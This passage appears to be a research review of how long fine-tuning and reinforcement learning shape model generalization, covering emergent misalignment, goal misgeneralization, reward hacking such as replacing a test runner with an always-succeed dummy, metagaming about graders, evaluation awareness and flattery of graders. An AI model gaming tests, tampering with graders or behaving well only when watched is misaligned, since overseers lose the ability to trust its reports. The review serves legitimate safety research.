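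Later changes to a model's weights may also undo its safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that aligned models tend to revert toward their pre-training behavior when their weights change again. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in models pre-trained on more data. Larger models may therefore keep their pre-trained abilities better through fine-tuning but lose the effects of safety training more easily.

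## Whether fine-tuning past task convergence narrows or broadens behavior

How much a model loses in fine-tuning depends on how long both pre-training and fine-tuning last. Researchers have found that continuing to fine-tune a model after it has learned nearly all of the new task can narrow its behavior, so that it loses abilities the task doesn't need. They have also found that it can broaden the task's effect, so that the model carries what it learned into unrelated situations.

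### Robustness in image models

Image classifiers that do better on a standard test usually also do better on a shifted version of it, and by a predictable amount. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked how far classifiers beat this prediction, which they call effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

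where β is a curve fitted to many ordinary classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later imitation of it, the curve predicts that a classifier with 90% accuracy on the first will get about 79.5% on the second.

Image classifiers pre-trained on large, varied datasets had effective robustness midway through fine-tuning, then gradually lost it. By the end, they had none left on one shifted version of ImageNet but kept some on two others. Classifiers trained from random weights never had a significant amount.

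But their accuracy rose on both the original and the shifted tests. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on CIFAR-10.1 midway through fine-tuning, then 95% and 88% at the end. The curve predicts 87.8% on CIFAR-10.1 for the final model, so its effective robustness drops from 2.5 points to almost nothing, even though its accuracy on that test rises by 6 points. The classifiers lost an advantage over other classifiers, which is a weaker effect than specialization in the strict sense.

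Forgetting the pre-training data doesn't seem to explain the loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet images back into fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a small network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet instead of 39%, but it kept no more of its effective robustness.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. On average across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on the training distribution (85% against 83%) but less accurate outside it (59% against 66%).

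A tiny network can show the mechanism they propose. Its output is v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the last layer and pre-training has set b₁ and b₂ to 1. The right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example. Linear probing raises v to 2 and gets all inputs right. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together, but b₂ stays at 1 because the examples provide no gradient for it. If v starts at zero and training takes very small steps, v ends at about 1.25 and b₁ at about 1.60. The network then computes about 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training examples but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

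Stopping early would not help this network. The weight on x₂ equals v, which rises steadily toward 1.25, so the network is furthest from the right answer at the start. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for larger linear networks, assuming good pre-trained features and a large shift. In their experiments, training the last layer first and then the whole network raised accuracy outside the training distribution by 10% over ordinary fine-tuning. The damage therefore depends more on which weights change than on how long training lasts. It also isn't universal, since *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found the reverse ranking, with 73% for full fine-tuning and 61% for linear probing.

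### Reasoning in language models

A language model trained on a card game is a clear case of narrowing. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to combine the numbers on four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the shifted test.

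Accuracy under the new rule rose until about checkpoint 140 and then declined. Accuracy on new hands under the old rule kept improving and the loss on them kept falling, which rules out overfitting. The model was specializing in the strict sense, because its accuracy under the new rule fell in absolute terms.

Jin and colleagues found a similar decline when they fine-tuned two Qwen models on mathematics and reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on six other benchmarks fell from 55.3 at its best checkpoint to 51.1 at the end, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 46.4 to 42.0. Measuring from the best checkpoint exaggerates the decline, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. The larger model's scores dropped by 9 points on instruction following and 7 on truthfulness, but barely changed on graduate-level science questions.

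Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that longer fine-tuning made models more general. They trained the models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had improved little in other subjects and got worse in some. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on science questions. Early in training, models wrote very long answers that kept following unproductive paths, but their answers later became shorter and more accurate.

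Repetition helped as well. With the same batch size and number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Performance declined late in training only when Ren and colleagues kept the step size constant for 16 passes. When they also doubled the step size, the decline was broad and included mathematics, which looks more like general damage than specialization.

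In the card game, the learned habit of counting a king as 10 conflicts with the new rule, whereas on these benchmarks the habit of checking one's work is useful in programming as well as in mathematics. This difference doesn't explain why Jin and colleagues' Qwen models also declined on ordinary benchmarks. Those models were smaller and from an older generation, and Ren and colleagues found that weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without becoming better at it.

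After training on mathematics, even the models that generalized well answered harmful requests more often, sometimes with written reasoning that described the answer as educational. The effect was much larger when the training examples contained long reasoning than when they contained only short solutions. A single run can therefore extend an ability to new subjects while weakening the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

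### A narrow task with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence to make money quickly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes later studies that produced the effect with bad advice on other subjects and with reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

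Fine-tuning on insecure code is a useful test case because the task is narrow and the test questions have little to do with it. If longer training only made a model specialize in insecure code, its answers to unrelated questions should stay roughly the same.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, usually with two random seeds. Another language model scored each completion of their 240 unfinished sentences from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best behavior. They did not simply compare each model with itself before training, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken good behavior. Even after training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 22% of the time. They therefore defined emergent misalignment as a significant gap between two fine-tuned versions of the same model:

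gap = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

This comparison doesn't measure damage that both kinds of training cause, so a small gap doesn't mean that a fine-tuned model is safe.

Only 2 of the 12 models showed a significant gap on both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 had gaps of 3.1 and 4.4 points, and Qwen3-235B had gaps of 1.0 and 1.2. Three others showed a gap on one seed. Larger models tended to have larger gaps, but this correlation depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

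### Stopping early

For each of the seven runs with a significant gap, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without one. They then measured how much of its final skill at writing insecure code the model had reached by that point. These are the results:

| Model | Seed | Last checkpoint without a significant gap (of 40 steps) | Share of the task learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
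| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

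Schreiber and Goldstein use "overtrained" to describe models from late in a single pass over 5,400 examples. The whole pass took about 40 steps, and by step 8 the model had trained on only about 1,000 examples. Small transformers, by contrast, took millions of steps to lose in-context learning.

The DeepSeek-V3.1 runs are the best evidence that a model can learn the task before it becomes misaligned, because the last checkpoint without a significant gap came only a fifth of the way through training. The 98.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is less informative because the measure counts the skill at the end of the run as 100%, and a checkpoint at step 36 of 40 will usually score close to that. A model without a significant gap could also still be misaligned. With 720 completions per model, the test could miss a small effect, and choosing the latest checkpoint that passes favors checkpoints where noise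 hid one.

The timing was different when the training data consisted of reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 38.6% of the progress in training loss, and none reached 90% of that progress before becoming misaligned. The 38.6% measures progress in loss rather than skill at the task, so it isn't directly comparable to the 93%. The test sentences also covered harm and human safety, which are much closer to medical advice than to code, so some of the early misalignment may just reflect the models learning the intended task.

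The timing was different for truthfulness. After training on insecure code, 13 runs became less truthful on a standard set of questions. Stopping early could prevent this in 11 of them, but in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, truthfulness had already declined by the time the model had learned 6% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein distinguish models that solve the task and then generalize from models that generalize first, but the same model can do either depending on what they measure.

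OpenAI doesn't release intermediate checkpoints of models fine-tuned through its service, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the step size for GPT-4o to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points.

Stopping early may sometimes hide misalignment rather than prevent it. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave the models hostile system prompts (instructions that precede the user's message), the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the secure-code version. Early stopping worked better on DeepSeek-V3.1. When the prompt called for evil behavior, the early-stopped version gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the secure-code version.

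### Misalignment and the training loss

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a steadier relationship. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the training loss fell, though with fluctuations. Halving the loss from 2 to 1 would therefore add about as much misalignment as halving it from 1 to 0.5.

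They also looked for a solution that fits the training data equally well without the broad misalignment. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the step size. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower loss also behaved better. The largest difference in behavior among these pairs shrank as they used more test samples, as it would if it were mostly noise. None of the schedules broke the link between lower loss and worse behavior, but they tried them on only one model and one dataset.

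A steady rise can look like a late onset if the test detects only large effects. Suppose misalignment grows by 0.3 points each time the loss halves, and the smallest gap a test can detect is 0.8 points. Misalignment will seem to appear at the third halving, when the model's task performance may have nearly plateaued. This could reconcile some of the two groups' results, but probably not those for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the gap stayed near zero through step 8 and then grew sharply.

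The data may matter more, since financial advice resembles the medical advice that caused early misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the models' scores without subtracting a control's, so their curves include any damage that harmless fine-tuning would have caused. That damage can be substantial. Models they trained on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum became somewhat misaligned, though less than models trained on the most downvoted answers.

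Misalignment can also return when developers try to block it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared the internal activations of an ordinary and a misaligned version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They identified 20 features (directions in these activations) that could make the ordinary model misaligned or repair the misaligned one. Then they fine-tuned the ordinary model again with the loss

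total loss = task loss + λ · (average penalty for harmful changes in the features)

where λ sets the strength of the constraint. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in its harmful direction from its value in the original model, and then it grows with the square of the difference. At one strong setting, a single pass of training produced 93% less misalignment on average across six subjects, while performance on the narrow tasks fell by only about 4%.

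With further training passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong constraints. It also returned when the researchers froze the layers after the constrained one, so changes in those layers cannot fully explain it. Replacing the activations at the constrained layer with those of the original model removed the misalignment. The researchers also found new harmful features at that layer, and constraining these too reduced the misalignment. The model had apparently learned another way to represent what the constraint blocked.

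This suggests that training keeps pushing the model toward misalignment after the first pass. However, the extra passes repeated the same 5,900 examples, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with new examples.

### Why training favors the broad solution

Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn general misalignment more easily than misbehavior on a single topic. They compare the broad and narrow solutions by efficiency and stability. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument that the broad solution is more stable, has a lower loss and has more influence on the pre-training distribution.

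If the broad solution is more efficient, meaning it lowers the loss more for the same amount of weight change, gradient descent will tend to find it first. If it is also stable, meaning its loss stays low when the weights shift, further training is less likely to move the model away from it.

The loss-complexity tradeoff suggests why the broad solution might have these advantages. A model that writes insecure code but behaves well otherwise has to represent both the bad behavior and when to use it. The training examples are all about code, so the broad solution can leave out this condition and fit the data equally well. If leaving it out makes the broad solution simpler, the tradeoff should favor that solution from the start and by a growing margin. That fits the models that generalized first, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 learned the task before it became misaligned.

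Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is one broad solution. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the center of the training data in the model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the center drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance predicts individual answers less well than −0.73 suggests.

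The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code or code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The internal direction associated with misalignment differed between models trained on code and models trained on advice. Removing the code model's direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. The cause of the broad effect is still in dispute, and Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

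### Displacement rather than specialization

In these experiments, longer training spreads a new disposition to other situations, where it displaces earlier good behavior. If general decay were the cause, models trained on good examples should also get worse.

Domingues and colleagues tested this with 8 models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and misalignment in these models barely changed. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data and separately measured whether the models had become less capable or coherent. The new disposition is therefore broad, but it varies between models. Those with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in how much they deceived, discriminated or gave dangerous advice.

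Li and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, harmful behavior faded as prompts became less like the training data. This distance didn't matter when they used a prompt to make a model act evil, and it shouldn't matter after fine-tuning either if fine-tuning replaces the model's whole character. Fine-tuning seems to displace that character to varying degrees, most strongly on prompts that most resemble the training examples.

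It is also unclear how long the change lasts. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between fine-tuning on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned during another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again.

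Displacement complicates the view that longer training replaces shortcuts with general rules. DeepSeek-V3.1 first learned a narrow task and later behaved as if it had learned a more general rule, as that view predicts. But this rule was harmful, and a test that measured only whether the new behavior carried over to unfamiliar prompts would have scored it as progress.

Adding good examples from other subjects should make the narrow solution fit the training data better than the broad one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing in harmless data can make a model pass standard tests. But the model learned from the mixture to misbehave when a prompt contained cues resembling the harmful training data. It was still broadly misaligned on those prompts, even when they were about other subjects.

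## Whether long reinforcement learning ties behavior to the training environments

Fine-tuning can make a model's misbehavior depend on cues in the prompt, and reinforcement learning can directly reward that kind of dependence. The model works in environments, each made up of tasks, the tools for doing them, and a grader (the program or second model that assigns the reward). Developers train on a limited set of environments, and the graders don't all reward the same behavior.

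Suppose that half the graders only check whether some tests pass, while the other half also inspect the work for cheating. Honest work earns 0.6 on average from either kind. Tampering with the tests earns 1 from the first kind and 0 from the second. A model that is always honest averages 0.6, one that always tampers averages 0.5, and one that tampers only when the grader doesn't inspect for cheating averages 0.8. If the model identifies the grader correctly with probability q, its average is 0.3 + 0.5q, which is higher than the honest model's once q exceeds 0.6. Longer training on these environments then rewards better identification, but it doesn't reward any particular behavior where there is no grader.

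This incentive disappears if every grader detects tampering. But even with a single, correct grader, the model's behavior can come to depend on a feature of the environment that always accompanies the reward.

### Running past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to run past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gave the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This failure, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralization.

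Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence by comparing how probable an agent's path is, on average, for agents pursuing various goals and under arbitrary behaviors. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable for agents pursuing goals, its goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid world where they could calculate both probabilities, a path to the goal's old location was roughly 8 million times more probable for agents pursuing goals than under arbitrary behaviors. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the path was more probable under arbitrary behaviors.

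More training of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure after 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. "Get the coin" and "go right" both work on every one of those levels, so they earn the same reward.

A little variety can be enough to change this. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues' agents pursued the coin much more reliably, even though an agent that simply ran to the end would have missed the reward in at most 2% of levels. More random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level taught the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the cheese was always near one corner, agents kept using location as a cue until the region containing the cheese was quite large. These experiments varied the levels rather than the length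 of training, so they don't show whether the successful agents first learned to run to the end.

Different parts of one agent can also learn different wrong goals. The CoinRun agent has a critic, which predicts future reward, and a policy, which chooses moves. The critic predicted the most reward next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy moved the agent on through it in all 114 cases.

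### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how goals from successive training stages combine. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, most of them with one goal object and then another, for 3 million steps per stage. They then had each agent choose between two objects, across 276 pairs. One score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, although training had not rewarded consistent preferences.

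Shape usually influenced these preferences more than color, and features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal's total value reaches a ceiling, and more noticeable features gain value faster.

For example, suppose the ceiling is 5 and shape gains value four times as fast as color. Training on a red cross gives crosses a value of 4 and red a value of 1. If the second goal is a black cross, it starts with a value of 4. Training adds the remaining 1, with 0.8 going to crosses and 0.2 to black, while red keeps its value of 1. The agent should choose a red diamond over a black one with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%, although its latest training rewarded black. Training longer on the black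 cross would not change this, because the updates stop at the ceiling.

The model predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young ran each agent's training only once and used a single type of network.

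### Reasoning about graders and tests

Unlike these agents, language models may mention the grader explicitly in their written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI measured how often o3, one of the company's reasoning models, did this at checkpoints during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, graders or oversight that are not part of the scenario in the prompt.

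On alignment tests, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned that the task might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment environments. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming, the broader category, increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since on one test metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. More recent training runs at OpenAI have shown the same trend.

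This is good evidence that longer reinforcement learning can increase reasoning about graders, but weaker evidence that such reasoning makes behavior worse. In a test where a model could falsify its answers to a safety board, metagaming increased, while the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but did not change significantly overall. The concern is that a model might behave well only when its reasoning suggests that someone is monitoring it.

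Later alignment training had mixed effects. On a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test where high scores would prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. The large drop on the log test is hard to interpret because the model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may just have stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

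Awareness of being tested also seems to influence recent models more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an Anthropic measure based on a model's internal activity. By that measure, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The finished models differ in many ways, so these figures can't isolate the effect of longer training.

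Written reasoning can also understate awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Explicit metagaming seems rare in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

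A model's stated belief that it is in a test may not explain its behavior, either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during a security evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

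### Selecting one policy from a mixture

If a model can already behave in several ways, reinforcement learning may only change how often it uses each. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built small models to show what could follow. A conditional policy is a way of responding that differs between kinds of prompt. They write the model as

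π(y|x) = Σ wᵢ·πᵢ(y|x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, πᵢ one of the policies and wᵢ its share of the mixture.

Their first model, based on Gemma 3 1B, had two policies called Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question marked "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of transcripts from each, so it answered as Alice or Bob with about equal probability.

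They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model began answering as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed. Training on B had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. It also appeared when the two kinds of prompt came from different question sets rather than being marked by labels.

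Another model had three policies, which answered questions labeled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions shifted the model to the policy with the 2025 cutoff, and then training on 2026 questions shifted it to the one with the 2026 cutoff, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Developers who regularly retrain on recent tasks could in principle face the same problem, because each round might fix only the tasks it covers.

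This is a constructed demonstration. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a workshop abstract on the same experiment, calls the construction "deliberately simple" and cautions that natural failures may look different. A greater limitation is that no policy in these mixtures answered every kind of question, so the experiments can't show what happens when reinforcement learning can select between a general policy and a narrow one.

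Barzdukas and colleagues' mathematics does cover that case. They make each wᵢ proportional to e^ηᵢ and let training adjust the numbers ηᵢ while the policies themselves stay fixed. Each ηᵢ then changes at the rate

wᵢ·(rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward in training and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the maximum fade away. Among those that earn the maximum, the one with the largest share at the start keeps gaining on the others.

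Suppose a general policy and a narrow policy both earn the full reward in training, and a third policy always fails. If they start with shares of 20%, 40% and 40%, the equation gives:

| Training time | General policy | Narrow policy | Failing policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 32 | 14% | 84% | 2% |
| 117 | 8% | 91% | 0.5% |

Between the last two rows, the average reward rises only from 98% to 99.5%, while the general policy's share falls by almost half. Longer training makes this model less general even though the narrow policy earns no more than the general one. If the general policy had started with the larger share, longer training would have favored it instead. In this idealized case, the outcome depends on which policies the model has before reinforcement learning begins and how common each one is.

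### Cues from earlier training data

Real models do enter reinforcement learning with behavior that depends on incidental cues. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this dependence to the way developers combine separate datasets, each intended to teach one behavior. The paper studies Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data. In about 250 examples in that data, the response rejects a false claim about an invention, such as the claim implied by asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

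Murray and colleagues trained models on different versions of the data to test whether the examples caused the denials. Removing some of the examples that reject false claims reduced the wrong denials, and so did adding examples that accept true claims. The model had evidently learned to respond to the form of the question instead of checking the claim.

Tülu 3 kept responding to another cue, the formula-typesetting notation LaTeX, after reinforcement learning. LaTeX appears in 23% of the prompts in one of its mathematics datasets, compared with 0.07% in the others. Most answers in that dataset use a Python algebra tool that the finished model doesn't have. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their meaning, the model tried to use the tool 50% more often, made up the tool's output, and got more answers wrong. This continued after reinforcement learning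 on mathematics, even though that training rewarded correct answers.

The LaTeX result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove a harmful cue, but it doesn't show whether longer reinforcement learning would. In Murray and colleagues' preliminary tests, reinforcement learning weakened some learned cues and strengthened others. Their automated search also found misplaced behavior in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Because the search looked specifically for failures, it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use.

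### How far reward hacking spreads

If reinforcement learning tied behavior completely to the training environments, tricks learned there would not carry over to new ones. In 2026, researchers tested this by training two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in varied coding environments that allowed reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grader. The models found the hacks themselves, and GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success.

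Hacking also increased in environments with a different structure that the researchers had kept out of training. One tested whether a model would speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. GPT-OSS hacked this environment more often as training went on, and it found methods the researchers hadn't expected, such as computing results before the timer started.

But the models hacked much more often in software tasks than elsewhere. In a maze task, a model could have found the file that calculated the reward but rarely looked for it. When it did look, it exploited the file successfully. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a collection of tricks and some tendency to use them, rather than a general drive to maximize reward.

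The models' broader behavior hardly changed. On six behavioral tests, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, the rate of misalignment stayed near zero, apart from one kind of failure that Kimi K2.5 already showed before training. An instruction never to cheat reduced hacking only briefly, and training the models to hack despite that instruction didn't produce broader misalignment either. The models are not simply immune to emergent misalignment, since both can develop it through ordinary fine-tuning.

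MacDiarmid and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2025 that reward hacking in Anthropic's own coding environments did lead to broad misalignment. They had first trained their model on documents describing the hacks, which may have taught it to associate hacking with bad character. The two studies also used different models and environments, so the documents are only one possible explanation for the different results. The researchers who trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced more consistent reward-seeking.

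### Whether reinforcement learning widens reasoning

Reinforcement learning could also narrow the range of problems a model can solve, even while its usual score improves. Researchers check this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set. After reinforcement learning, it has a 60% chance on seven problems in ten and no chance on the rest. Its score with one attempt per problem rises from 10% to 42%. With 16 attempts per problem, however, the original model solves about 81% of the problems and the trained model solves only 70%.

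Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models solved more problems than trained models when given many attempts, although the trained models did better with one. Barzdukas and colleagues consider this finding closely related to their own account, in which training mainly makes existing behavior more frequent.

*ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The researchers penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. The trained model solved some problems that the base model got wrong on every attempt.

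If a base model fails a problem 256 times but solves it after reinforcement learning, the ability isn't necessarily new. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Over 5,000 attempts it would almost certainly succeed, and reinforcement learning could then make the successful method more common. Longer training can therefore widen what a model can do in practice by finding and reinforcing answers that were previously very rare.

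Jin and colleagues' card-game experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can also restore lost ability. Fine-tuning had reduced the model's accuracy on games with changed card values, and reinforcement learning then recovered much of the loss. But it didn't produce a fundamentally better ability than the model had shown earlier in fine-tuning.

Longer training alone may not explain the difference between *ProRL* and Yue and colleagues' results, because the *ProRL* model was also trained on a broad mix of tasks with a limit on drift. An experiment could separate these effects by varying only the number of training steps and giving the base model thousands of attempts at each problem.

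## What follows for values at deployment

Developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach skills and to instill priorities such as honesty. Values generalize when the priorities a model shows in training also govern its behavior in new situations. The small transformers that lost their general solutions suggest that long training could gradually remove such priorities. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the same mathematics can support the opposite conclusion.

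### Why perfect data may not be enough

Suppose developers describe the behavior they want in a constitution and thousands of pages of detail, and the training data reflect all of it without error. The intended behavior then has a lower expected loss than any other. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a network could still learn a different behavior. Human values involve many special cases and fine distinctions, so representing them accurately may take many effective parameters. A cruder rule that gives the right answer on most training examples can take far fewer. The log-odds formula from singular learning theory gives the cruder rule more weight until there are enough examples for its worse fit to outweigh its simplicity.

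On this account, the model learns the misaligned solution early and the aligned one late, so more training helps. The same formula applied in the regression experiments, but there the late solution was the one that failed on new tasks.

Compressing a model before release could undo some of the benefit. Quantization and pruning (removing weights) tend to make a model simpler but less accurate, which would favor the cruder rule again.

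Some simple rules could also be dangerous. For example, the training data of future systems may contain the pattern that people make worse decisions than a very capable AI. A system that learned this pattern might sideline people without openly contradicting them.

The argument is a proof of concept. Nobody appears to have measured the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a value in a language model, so we don't know whether developers use enough alignment data to reach the switch. The argument also assumes that the data reward exactly what developers want, but real graders make mistakes.

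### Honesty with graders who sometimes reward flattery

Suppose a model reviews people's work and learns whether graders prefer approval or criticism. In 90% of the training examples, the work deserves approval. In nearly all the rest, graders prefer honest criticism. But one example in a thousand is a bad poem, and graders always prefer praise for bad poems. The losses below follow from the share of examples each rule gets right, and the LLCs are invented:

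| Rule | Examples it gets right | Lowest possible loss | LLC | Number of examples at which it has the most weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve everything | 90.1% | 0.323 | 10 | Up to about 1,100 |
| Judge honestly | 99.9% | 0.008 | 60 | About 1,100 to 71,000 |
| Judge honestly, but praise every poem | 100% | 0 | 110 | Above about 71,000 |

Honesty is more complex than approving everything, because the model has to judge whether the work is good, but simpler than honesty with an exception for poems. Whether a value counts as simple therefore depends on the rule it competes with. In this example, more training first makes the model honest and much later makes it flatter poets. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' argument applies to the first change, and the argument that longer training ends in specialization applies to the second.

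If bad poems were half as common, the model would start flattering poets at about 138,000 examples instead of 71,000, so reducing a consistent bias among graders delays the problem without solving it. A small consistent bias is worse than an equal number of random mistakes, because no rule could predict random mistakes and an exception for poems would bring no benefit.

The outcome for honesty against any single rival depends on which rule is simpler and which fits the training data better:

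| | Honesty is simpler | Honesty is more complex |
| --- | --- | --- |
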